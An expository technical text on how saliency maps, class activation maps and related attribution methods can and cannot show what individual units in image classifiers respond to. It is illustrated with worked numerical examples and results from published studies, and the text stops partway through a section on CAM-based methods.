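# Saliency, class activation maps, random masking and TCAV as baselines for judging what units in vision networks respond to

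## Units, their responses and the two kinds of baseline

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "poodle" or "fire engine". It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to produce these scores. Training, rather than a person, determines what these numbers stand for. Researchers try to find out afterwards, and often report that one part of the network responds to dogs, for example, and another to wheels. Such claims are easy to make from a handful of pictures but much harder to test. Four methods published between 2013 and 2018 serve as reference points for testing them: gradient saliency, class activation mapping, random masking, and testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

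### From pixels to activation maps

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. AlexNet, the 2012 network often credited with starting the modern era of the field, is a convenient example. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its first layer as having 96 filters, each an 11-by-11 grid of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this. Each filter therefore yields a grid of numbers, one for each location, called its activation map. A filter together with its map is a channel.

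Later layers work in the same way, except that their filters read the maps of the layer below instead of colours. For channel $u$, image $x$ and location $p$, the activation is

$$a_u(x,p)=\max\Big(0,\;b_u+\sum_{c}\sum_{q}w_{u,c,q}\,a_c(x,p+q)\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the channels of the layer below, $q$ runs over the positions inside the filter's window, and the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training. The maximum turns negative sums into zero. Because the weights are the same at every $p$, the channel looks for one pattern everywhere, and its map records where that pattern turned up.

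Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer produces 256 maps of 13 by 13 cells, according to the layer sizes given for the same architecture in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The final three layers have no grid. The first two have 4,096 neurons each, with each neuron giving one number for the whole image, and the last gives the 1,000 class scores.

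A unit is a part of a network that gives one number for an input or for each image location, such as a neuron or a channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts any other function that turns an input into a single number. This includes directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a large set of components, few of them active at once.

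A single cell in a deep activation map can depend on a large part of the image. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, after the pooling that follows AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, one cell can depend on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the width of the picture. To rank whole images by a channel's response, researchers have to reduce each map to one number. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the peak value when they tested whether one channel of a scene classifier could pick out photographs of airplanes. The average is another option, but it can rank images differently, since a small dog in the corner may give a high peak and a low average.

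The probing dataset is the set of images on which researchers record a unit's responses in order to explain or score it. Its contents limit what they can learn about the unit. For example, if the dataset contains dogs but no wolves or foxes, no analysis of it can distinguish a unit that responds only to dogs from one that responds to dog-like animals in general.

A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped" or "dog". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, use the word more widely to include concepts that have no human description. Testing, though, requires labels for which images have the property. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel, to mark 1,825 concepts. Zhou and colleagues paid crowd workers to name what they saw. Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, found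 that about 30 pictures from a search engine could be enough.

### Where, which images, and to what effect

Suppose someone examines channel 87 in the last convolutional layer of a classifier and comes away calling it a dog unit. (The channel is invented.) The name could rest on any of three observations:

- **Location:** where in an image the unit responds. On a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the activation map is high over the dog's head and near zero elsewhere.
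- **Selectivity:** which images make the unit respond. Photographs with dogs give higher values than photographs without.
- **Effect:** what the unit does to the network's output. Forcing the channel to zero lowers the scores of the dog breeds.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The map over the lawn photograph would look the same if channel 87 responded to fur, and a bear or a sheepskin rug would then activate it just as well. If most dogs in the probing dataset wear a leash, the channel could also be selective for dog photographs while its high activations fall on the leash.

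The gap between selectivity and effect is wider still, and a little notation shows why. Oikarinen and colleagues separate explanations of a unit's input side from explanations of its output side. Selectivity belongs to the function $x \rightarrow a_k(x)$, from an image to the activation of unit $k$, which the layers up to and including the unit's own compute. Effect belongs to the function

$$z \rightarrow g\big(z,\;a_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

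where $z$ is a value that the experimenter forces on the unit, $a_{\neg k}(x)$ stands for the activations of all the other units in its layer, and $g$ is the remainder of the network. The two functions have no weights in common. One could set every weight leading out of channel 87 to zero, and its maps and its ranking of the images would stay exactly as they were, while its effect on the output vanished.

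Bau and colleagues looked for the channels that matter most to the class "ski resort" in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and measured how well the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The four channels whose removal did the most damage, out of 512, matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four together reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Naming channels by the class they affect would label all four "ski resort", which is not what any of them responds to.

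A separate dispute is whether selective units matter much to the output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba, 2018) examined an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more harm to overall performance than removing other units. The ski resort experiment suggests that overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether these units matter. Removing the 20 most important channels cut ski resort accuracy to 53.5%, close to guessing, but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

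Some researchers want more than one of these observations before naming a unit after a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue" in a language model, which should respond strongly to the word, stay near zero otherwise, and push the model's output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. That seems the right standard for an unqualified claim. Much of the literature meets only part of it, which is fine if the claim is weakened accordingly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly argues that a recognisable concept in a synthetic image, optimised to excite a unit as strongly as possible, does not show that the neuron plays that concept's part in the prediction.

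### What the strongest images leave out

The usual evidence that a unit is selective is a grid of the images that activate it most. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the top 60 images for each unit and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fit more than three quarters of their images.

Even if every image on such a sheet shows a dog, the unit may not respond to most dogs. Suppose the probing dataset holds 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of them with dogs, and channel 87 responds strongly to 200 close-ups of long-eared dogs facing the camera but not at all to the other 4,800 dog photographs. Its top 60 images could still all show dogs. The 4,800 misses would not appear on the sheet, which includes only images to which the channel responded.

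Gale and colleagues found a unit much like this in AlexNet, with monarch butterflies in place of dogs. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated neuron 1199 in the first fully connected layer, 59 showed monarchs. However, the dataset had 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them, and 72 monarch images gave an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also many other images. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch. If anything, these figures overstate how well the unit detects monarchs, since the dataset contained only images that AlexNet had classified correctly.

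In the same study, channel 183 of the fifth convolutional layer is a plausible candidate for a dog unit. Volunteers who saw synthetic images for it agreed on the label "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. However, the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they grant that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They also accept that neuron 1199 responds to something more common in monarchs than elsewhere. Monarchs made up fewer than one image in 500, so even a small error rate on the other images produces thousands of false alarms. But the evidence does rule out the plain reading of the contact sheet, that the neuron is on for monarchs and off for other things.

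A sheet that shows only the images a unit responds to can also make an overly broad label look right. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, and a probing dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. Someone who sees only those three pictures could call it an "animal" unit, because the label fits all of them. They would need to see that the unit is inactive on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo to notice the mistake.

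Images further down the ranking also help show what a unit responds to, but they need careful interpretation. Oikarinen and Weng, whose *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) method names units automatically, sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. Their labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples showed quite different things, except for simple concepts such as colours. They point out that this is partly because the probing dataset contains few images of each complex concept. In the butterfly case, the top 1% would be about 7,200 images, and more than four fifths of them would have to show something else even if the unit detected monarchs perfectly.

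### Comparison methods, controls and fill values

For these reasons, a single number for a unit is hard to interpret without a comparison. Papers call this comparison a baseline, but they use the word in two senses.

A comparison method is an established or simpler method that a new one should beat. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and compared it with gradient saliency at drawing boxes around objects. A control, such as an untrained network, cannot reflect what the trained network learned, so its score shows what is possible without that learning. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) saw the need for this kind of safeguard when they introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, because it returns a direction in activation space even for a random set of images.

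A unit score measures how well a proposed concept matches a unit's responses over the probing dataset. Suppose a new method labels channel 87 "dog" with a unit score of 0.60, while the label from an older comparison method scores 0.50. Suppose we then run the new method on a control, a copy of the network with random weights, and the labels it finds there score 0.55 on average. The new method still scores higher than the older one, but most of its 0.60 does not depend on training. Comparing a method with an older one therefore cannot replace comparing it with a control, because both methods' scores may include the same amount that is unrelated to training.

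Some papers also use "baseline" in a separate sense. To hide part of an image, an experimenter must replace it with something, such as grey, blur or noise, and these papers call this fill value the baseline. In Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the "baseline" is a reference input, such as an all-black image, from which their method measures each pixel's contribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the choice of baseline as a setting that depends on what it means for a feature to be missing. A fill value is part of a method and has no score of its own, so other methods can't outperform it.

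### What each method was built for

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents gradient saliency, which ranks the pixels of an image by how strongly a small change in each would move a class score. Class activation mapping sums the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its importance to a class, to show which regions count towards that class. Both methods locate the evidence for a class, not a unit's response.

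Random masking hides parts of an image and records the change in a class score or a unit's activation. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches in their 2014 study to find which regions drove a unit's activation. The best-known later version, RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), locates the regions that matter to a class prediction. TCAV instead measures an effect, namely whether moving a layer's activations in the direction of a concept raises a class score. TCAV builds that direction from example images, so it is not a unit found in the network. None of the four methods was designed to establish selectivity.

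Saliency, class activation mapping and TCAV all started from a class prediction, so each needs adapting before it can be used to study a single unit such as channel 87. Saliency needs only a small change, since the gradient can start from the unit's activation instead of the class score. Simonyan and colleagues noted that the technique applies to activity in any layer. Class activation mapping is harder to adapt because its class weights have no counterpart for a single channel, and without them only the channel's own activation map remains. With TCAV, the experimenter has to decide how the concept's direction relates to the unit, because a layer can be sensitive to "dog" without any one channel in it representing the concept.

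## Gradient saliency traced back from a single unit

A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the score depends on that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues carried this idea over to deep networks. These are far from linear overall, but for small changes around one image $x_0$, a linear function approximates the class score $S_c$ well:

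$$S_c(x)\approx w^\top x+b,\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the score, meaning its derivatives with respect to the pixel values. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and the saliency map uses the largest of their absolute values. A single pass of backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, gives the whole map.

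To trace saliency from a single channel, researchers instead differentiate its activation $a_u$ at one location $p$, often the one where the channel is most active:

$$M_u(i)=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial a_u(x,p)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|$$

Here $i$ is a pixel and $k$ one of its three colour values.

### Sensitivity and share of the response

A small example shows what these numbers mean. Take an image of three grey pixels with values $x=(3,1,2)$, three hidden neurons and one unit $a$:

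$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)=4,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2+x_3)=3,\qquad h_3=\max(0,\,x_3-x_1)=0$$

$$a=\max(0,\;2h_1-h_2+3h_3)=5$$

The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called a ReLU. Around this image, $h_3$ is off and the other two neurons are on, so the unit reduces to $a=2x_1+x_2-x_3$ and its gradient is $(2,1,-1)$. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2. Taking absolute values turns the map into $(2,1,1)$, which hides that brightening pixel 3 lowers the activation.

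Pixel 1 has the largest gradient, but setting it to zero leaves the unit's activation unchanged. $h_1$ falls to 1, $h_3$ switches on with a value of 2, and the activation is $2-3+6=5$, as before. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes to pixel 1, but it doesn't include the effect of a neuron, such as $h_3$, that switches on only after a larger change.

The opposite error also occurs. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example of $F(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. This is called saturation. A simpler version of the problem affects any ReLU unit that is off, because its gradient is zero at every pixel. Gradient saliency therefore cannot explain why a particular dog photograph fails to activate channel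 87, the invented "dog unit", unless the researcher takes the gradient of the sum that enters the unit's ReLU.

A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by its pixel value. In the three-pixel example this gives $(6,1,-2)$, which adds up to the activation of 5 because the network has no offsets. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this does not help with saturation, because the product is still zero when the derivative is zero.

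Integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does help. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the image, and then multiplies by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial a_u\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $F$, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the unit's activation on the image and on the reference, which is called completeness. An attribution can still differ from the effect of removing a pixel. With an all-black reference, integrated gradients gives pixel 1 in the example a value of 6, because the three pixels brighten together along the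 line and $h_3$ never switches on.

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_u(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_u(x+\epsilon_j),\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaged gradient is slightly less local than the plain gradient but much clearer. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the same averaging also made integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, described below, look more coherent. A clearer picture may be easier to read but no more informative about the unit.

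### Two ways to change the backward pass

Other methods get sharper pictures by changing how the signal passes back through each ReLU. Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU when the network processed the image, and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The signal that continues downwards is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & R\cdot\mathbf 1[y>0]\\
\text{DeConvNet:}\quad & R\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]\\
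\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R\cdot\mathbf 1[y>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The gradient blocks the signal at neurons that were off. DeConvNet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), blocks negative signals instead. It sets every activation in the layer to zero except the chosen one, then reverses the pooling, the ReLU and the filtering of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from the ReLU step, this is the same computation as the gradient.

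Guided backpropagation blocks a signal at a ReLU if either ordinary backpropagation or DeConvNet would block it. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method because DeConvNet did not produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers of the paper's network, which had no max-pooling. Guided backpropagation discards all negative signals, which belong to neurons that lower the activation of the chosen unit.

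In the three-pixel example, the rules treat the hidden neurons as follows:

| Hidden neuron | Enters ReLU ($y$) | Signal from unit ($R$) | Gradient | DeConvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Map over the pixels** | | | (2, 1, −1) | (−1, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 0) |

DeConvNet assigns its highest value to pixel 3, even though brightening that pixel lowers the unit's activation. Guided backpropagation assigns pixel 3 a value of zero because the only active neuron the pixel feeds into lowers the unit's activation. Neither map is a derivative of the unit's activation.

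The guided pictures are nonetheless striking. Springenberg and colleagues showed them in rows, one for each filter, using the ten image patches that activated that filter most. The rows look very different, but each uses different patches, so the differences could come from the images rather than the filters.

### Changing the unit and keeping the image

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) distinguishes two inputs to a backward pass, the unit from which it starts and a record of how the network processed the image. The record consists of which ReLUs were on and which location supplied the maximum in each pooling window. An image that strongly excites a unit is already representative of that unit, so a map that seems to reveal what the unit responds to may do so because of the choice of image.

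In "Salient Deconvolutional Networks", Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the record of that forward pass fixed, and changed only the starting point for tracing back. They started from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random among those that gave a non-zero picture, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They tested the last pooling layer and the layer of class scores, using DeConvNet, the plain gradient and their own DeSaliNet, which has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. The pictures barely changed, particularly in the layer of class scores. Even the random mixture, which corresponds to no single unit, gave much the same picture as the most active neuron.

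Mahendran and Vedaldi made the comparison by eye and did not quantify the similarity. They measured how much information the record holds by training networks to reconstruct the image with the help of different parts of the record. Using both the ReLU states and the pooling locations gave a reconstruction error 15% lower than using the pooling locations alone, and 46% lower than using the ReLU states alone. The record contains only where filters responded and whether neurons were on, not how strongly they activated, but that is enough to redraw many of the image's edges.

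Maps from the last pooling layer often cover only part of the image, which makes them look selective. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that maps from a network with random weights covered much the same area. This area reflects which part of the image can influence the neuron, which the architecture fixes. Two units at different locations would therefore give different maps even if they detected the same thing.

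None of this prevents a map from finding the main object in a photograph. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-marked objects, Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from AlexNet's highest class score to start a standard segmentation algorithm. They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and the true region divided by the area that either of them covers:

| Starting map | Mean IoU (%) |
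|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.6 |
| DeConvNet | 48.3 |
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 46.3 |

The blob, a control that uses neither the network nor the content of the photograph, comes within two points of DeConvNet. The gradient beats the blob by almost eleven points. But the gradient was also among the methods whose maps barely changed with the starting neuron, so it evidently picks out the object that the network has detected. A map from channel 87 that lights up over a dog is therefore weak evidence about channel 87, since another channel's map might light up there too.

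### Why the modified rules redraw the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation can reproduce an image with an untrained network. The simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and an output layer of random weights.

Consider a single patch of the image, $y$, as a vector. Random filters $w_i$ point in all directions equally. The filters that switch on are those with $w_i\cdot y>0$, so all of them lean towards $y$. If we average many of these, their sideways components cancel and a multiple of $y$ remains. Guided backpropagation computes nearly this average, because it drops the filters that were off and gives the others only positive coefficients:

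$$\sum_i \max(0,v_i)\;w_i\;\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\;\approx\;C\,y$$

Here $v_i$ is the signal that reaches filter $i$ from the chosen class, and $C$ is a positive number. Choosing a different class changes the individual $v_i$, but with enough filters the sum hardly changes. Repeating this for every patch reconstructs the image.

The plain gradient also drops the filters that were off, but its coefficients $v_i$ are positive and negative in equal measure, so the sum averages to zero and the map is noise. DeConvNet has only positive coefficients, but it includes the filters that were off, which point away from $y$ and cancel the others. Its maps are therefore also noise unless the network has max-pooling. The maximum in a pooling window usually comes from a location where the filter was on, so sending the signal back only to the recorded locations mostly excludes the filters that were off.

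Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, and adding max-pooling made the DeConvNet picture recognisable too. Small filters are essential because the number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. In a network where every hidden neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 neurons did not give as good a picture as 64 small filters.

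Training only partly changes this result. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation reproduces the image with much of the background missing. The same patches remain whichever class one starts from, even though the map looks like attention to the object. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to hidden units, proposing that any two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a larger successor to AlexNet, give almost the same modified map. The support for this step is weaker because it rests on the similar spread of weights in two randomly chosen neurons. Two neurons can have the same spread of weights but apply them to different inputs.

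They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the DeConvNet and guided maps stayed almost the same, as one would expect if those two methods mostly redraw the photograph.

### Does the plain gradient pass?

The two papers disagree about the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that its maps barely changed with the starting neuron, while Nie and colleagues describe it as very sensitive to the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for DeConvNet or guided backpropagation.

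However, it was also much larger in a VGG-16 with random weights. According to their own theory, this is because gradient maps from a random network resemble noise, and two samples of noise are far apart. A large distance therefore does not show that either map marks the right pixels. The two findings are compatible if individual pixels change a great deal while the bright region stays over the same object, since someone comparing fuzzy maps by eye would notice where the region is.

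In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used a measure that is easier to interpret, the rank correlation between the maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely. They computed it for 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer. Methods that add up signed values over channels, including a summed version of the gradient and Grad-CAM, a kind of class activation map, had negative correlations, because regions that counted for the likely class tended to count against the unlikely one. The test's outcome can therefore depend on how the derivatives at each location are combined and whether their signs are kept. Like Nie and colleagues, Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps for different classes, not different hidden units, so their results apply to a unit such as channel 87 only by analogy.

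### Sending the signal through chosen channels

Later methods start from a class score again but let the signal through only at selected channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built on an older technique that divides a class score among the neurons of each layer in turn. If neuron $i$ supplies $z_{ij}$ of the total input $z_j$ to neuron $j$, it receives the same fraction of $j$'s relevance $R_j$. The conditional version adds a mask:

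$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\;\mathbf 1[j\in\theta]\;R_j$$

where $\theta$ is the set of channels that the researcher has chosen in that layer. With $\theta$ containing only channel 87 and the class "poodle" at the output, the map shows which pixels matter to the poodle score by way of channel 87.

Achtibat and colleagues describe four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the channels' activation maps were partly alike, but their conditional maps for the class "remote control" differed. Two channels associated with round buttons received positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, and the fourth received none although it was active. For the class "laptop" on a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

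Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, get a similar map from the ordinary gradient, without a special backward rule. By the chain rule, the derivative of a class score $S$ is a sum over all the channels in a layer, and they keep only the terms for the channel of interest:

$$C_i^{(u)}=x_i\sum_{p}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_u(p)}\,\frac{\partial a_u(p)}{\partial x_i}$$

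Summing these maps over every channel in the layer gives the usual gradient-times-input map for the class. Melander and colleagues made such maps for groups of channels in ResNet-50, another image classifier. The maps for two groups associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs of several classes, though this is again a judgement by eye.

These maps combine two of the observations that can support a claim about a unit, location and effect, so a difference that arises in later layers can be mistaken for a difference in the unit itself. Suppose a class score in the three-pixel example rises by 0.5 when $a$ increases by 1. The contribution map is then half of $(6,1,-2)$, or $(3,0.5,-1)$. For a class score that falls by 0.5, the map is $(-3,-0.5,1)$. The pixels and their proportions are the same, and only the weight leading out of the unit has changed.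 The reversed signs for the button channels are likewise good evidence that the network uses those channels differently, but they do not show that the channels detect different things.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. Participants, 25 for each method, had to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With conditional maps and example images, they recognised the influence in 89% of cases where it was present and ruled it out in 73% of cases where it was absent. With integrated gradients the figures were 54% and 50%, close to guessing, yet this group reported the highest confidence. Because the conditional maps came with example images and the other methods' maps did not, it is unclear how much the maps themselves contributed.

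*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), which applies conditional maps to a network that takes DNA sequences as input, warns that when channels are selected from many candidates, some can look highly relevant by chance. Its method first tests which clusters of units carry information about the outcome beyond what the rest of the layer carries, limiting the chance of any false finding, and then draws maps only for the clusters that pass.

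### The unit-swap control

To count as evidence about one unit, a map should differ from the map for another unit on the same image. To check this for channel 87, a researcher would compute its map on a dog photograph, then do the same for other channels in the same layer that are also active there. Each trace should start from the same location, because maps traced from different locations can differ just because they cover different parts of the image. The researcher would then report the correlation between the maps over many photographs, keeping the signs of the values where the method provides them.

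Another channel that responds to dogs' heads ought to give a map similar to channel 87's, so it is more informative to compare channel 87 with channels that respond to other things, such as grass or fences. If their maps also highlight the dog, channel 87's map reflects the photograph and the network's general response to it, and should not be used to support the label "dog" for that channel in particular.

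Failing this control is more informative than passing it, because even an untrained network produces gradient maps that differ from one class to the next, and those maps mean nothing. A researcher also needs to test whether the map depends on what the network has learned, and can do so by randomizing the network's weights.

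## Class activation maps and the trivial map that scores well

Class activation mapping computes a weighted sum of the activation maps in the last convolutional layer, without tracing a signal back to the pixels. The resulting map is coarse, often 14 by 14 cells before it is enlarged to the size of the image, but it changes with the class. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

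### A weighted sum of activation maps

The method needs a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, a step called global average pooling replaces each channel's map with its average. A single layer of weights then turns these averages into class scores. If each map has $Z$ locations and $w^c_u$ is the weight from channel $u$ to class $c$, the class score is

$$S_c=\sum_u w^c_u\Big(\frac1Z\sum_p a_u(p)\Big)=\frac1Z\sum_p\;\sum_u w^c_u\,a_u(p)$$

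The two sums can change places because a channel's weight is the same at every location. The inner sum on the right is the class activation map:

$$M_c(p)=\sum_u w^c_u\,a_u(p)$$

The average of a class activation map over all locations is exactly the class score, so each cell shows how much that location adds to or subtracts from the score.

The rearrangement fails without global average pooling. AlexNet and VGG-16 feed every cell of every map into fully connected layers, which give a channel a separate weight for each location. The signal then passes through ReLUs and more layers before the class score, so no single number measures how much a channel contributes to a class. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained. The share of ImageNet images for which the top-ranked class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG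 and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet (44.9% with two extra convolutional layers). The maps therefore describe the modified networks rather than the original ones people wanted to explain.

The maps were better than gradient saliency at finding objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of a map's maximum, and counted an image as correct if one of the network's top five classes was right and its box was well placed. The modified VGG failed on 45.1% of images, against 51.5% for gradient saliency on the original VGG.

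Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of the class score over all locations of the channel's map:

$$\alpha^c_u=\frac1Z\sum_p\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_u(p)},\qquad L_c(p)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_u\alpha^c_u\,a_u(p)\Big)$$

With global average pooling, the derivative is $w^c_u/Z$ at every location, so the weights match those of the original method up to a constant factor. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor.

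Selvaraju and colleagues added the outer ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score, reasoning that regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Dropping the ReLU increased their localization error from 59.7% to 75.0%, but keeping it hides the regions that count against the class.

### Where the class map hides a unit

A small example shows why this matters for units. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels with these activation maps:

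$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If channel A has weight 2 and channel B has weight −1, the class activation map is

$$M=2A-B=\begin{pmatrix}6&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The four cells average 1.25, which is the class score. Grad-CAM divides each cell by 4 and sets the negative cell to zero, leaving 1.5 at top left, 0.25 at bottom right and zero elsewhere.

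A class map does not show where a given unit responds. Channel B responds most at the top right, where the class map is negative and Grad-CAM is zero. At the bottom right, channel B is active and the class map is positive, but only because channel A outweighs channel B. Choosing another class would change the weights and the class map, but not either channel's responses.

Enlarging channel B's activation map shows where the channel responds. Grad-CAM produces the same picture if its target is channel B's average activation, which is a valid choice because Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable activation as the target. The derivative of this average is 1/4 at every cell of B and zero at every cell of A, so the weighted sum is B divided by 4. The enlarged activation map is therefore the natural baseline for any more elaborate map of a unit's response. Researchers can also threshold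 it and use IoU to measure how much the resulting region overlaps a labelled object.

Zhou and colleagues kept the two questions apart in the same way. They used the class weights only to choose channels, then showed each channel's own strongest responses. The channels with the largest weights for "Lakeland terrier" responded to dogs' faces and body fur.

A cell in the enlarged map can depend on far more of the image than the square it covers. If the map for channel 87 peaks over a dog's ear, the channel could still be responding to the whole head.

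### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over locations, which discards the information about which locations matter. Suppose a network without global average pooling has only channel A from the example, and multiplies its bottom-right cell by 4 and the other three by 0. The score is 4, all from the bottom-right cell. The average derivative is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is A itself, which peaks at the top-left cell even though that cell has no effect on the score.

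Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each cell by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

$$H_c(p)=\sum_u\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_u(p)}\,a_u(p)$$

In the example, this gives 4 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. Draelos and Carin proved that, for networks ending in one fully connected layer, these values are the terms that add up to the class score, apart from the offset. If the network has global average pooling before that layer, as ResNets do, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree on the last convolutional layer. The error therefore affects networks such as VGG-16, and maps taken from earlier layers.

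Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested class activation maps on a network that could not use part of the image. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with every weight leading out of the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the final activation maps fixed at zero. Cells in the upper rows still depend on some of the pixels below them, so only the lowest 54 rows of the image, or 24% of its area, had no influence on the output. The network still included the right class in its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the version without zeroed weights.

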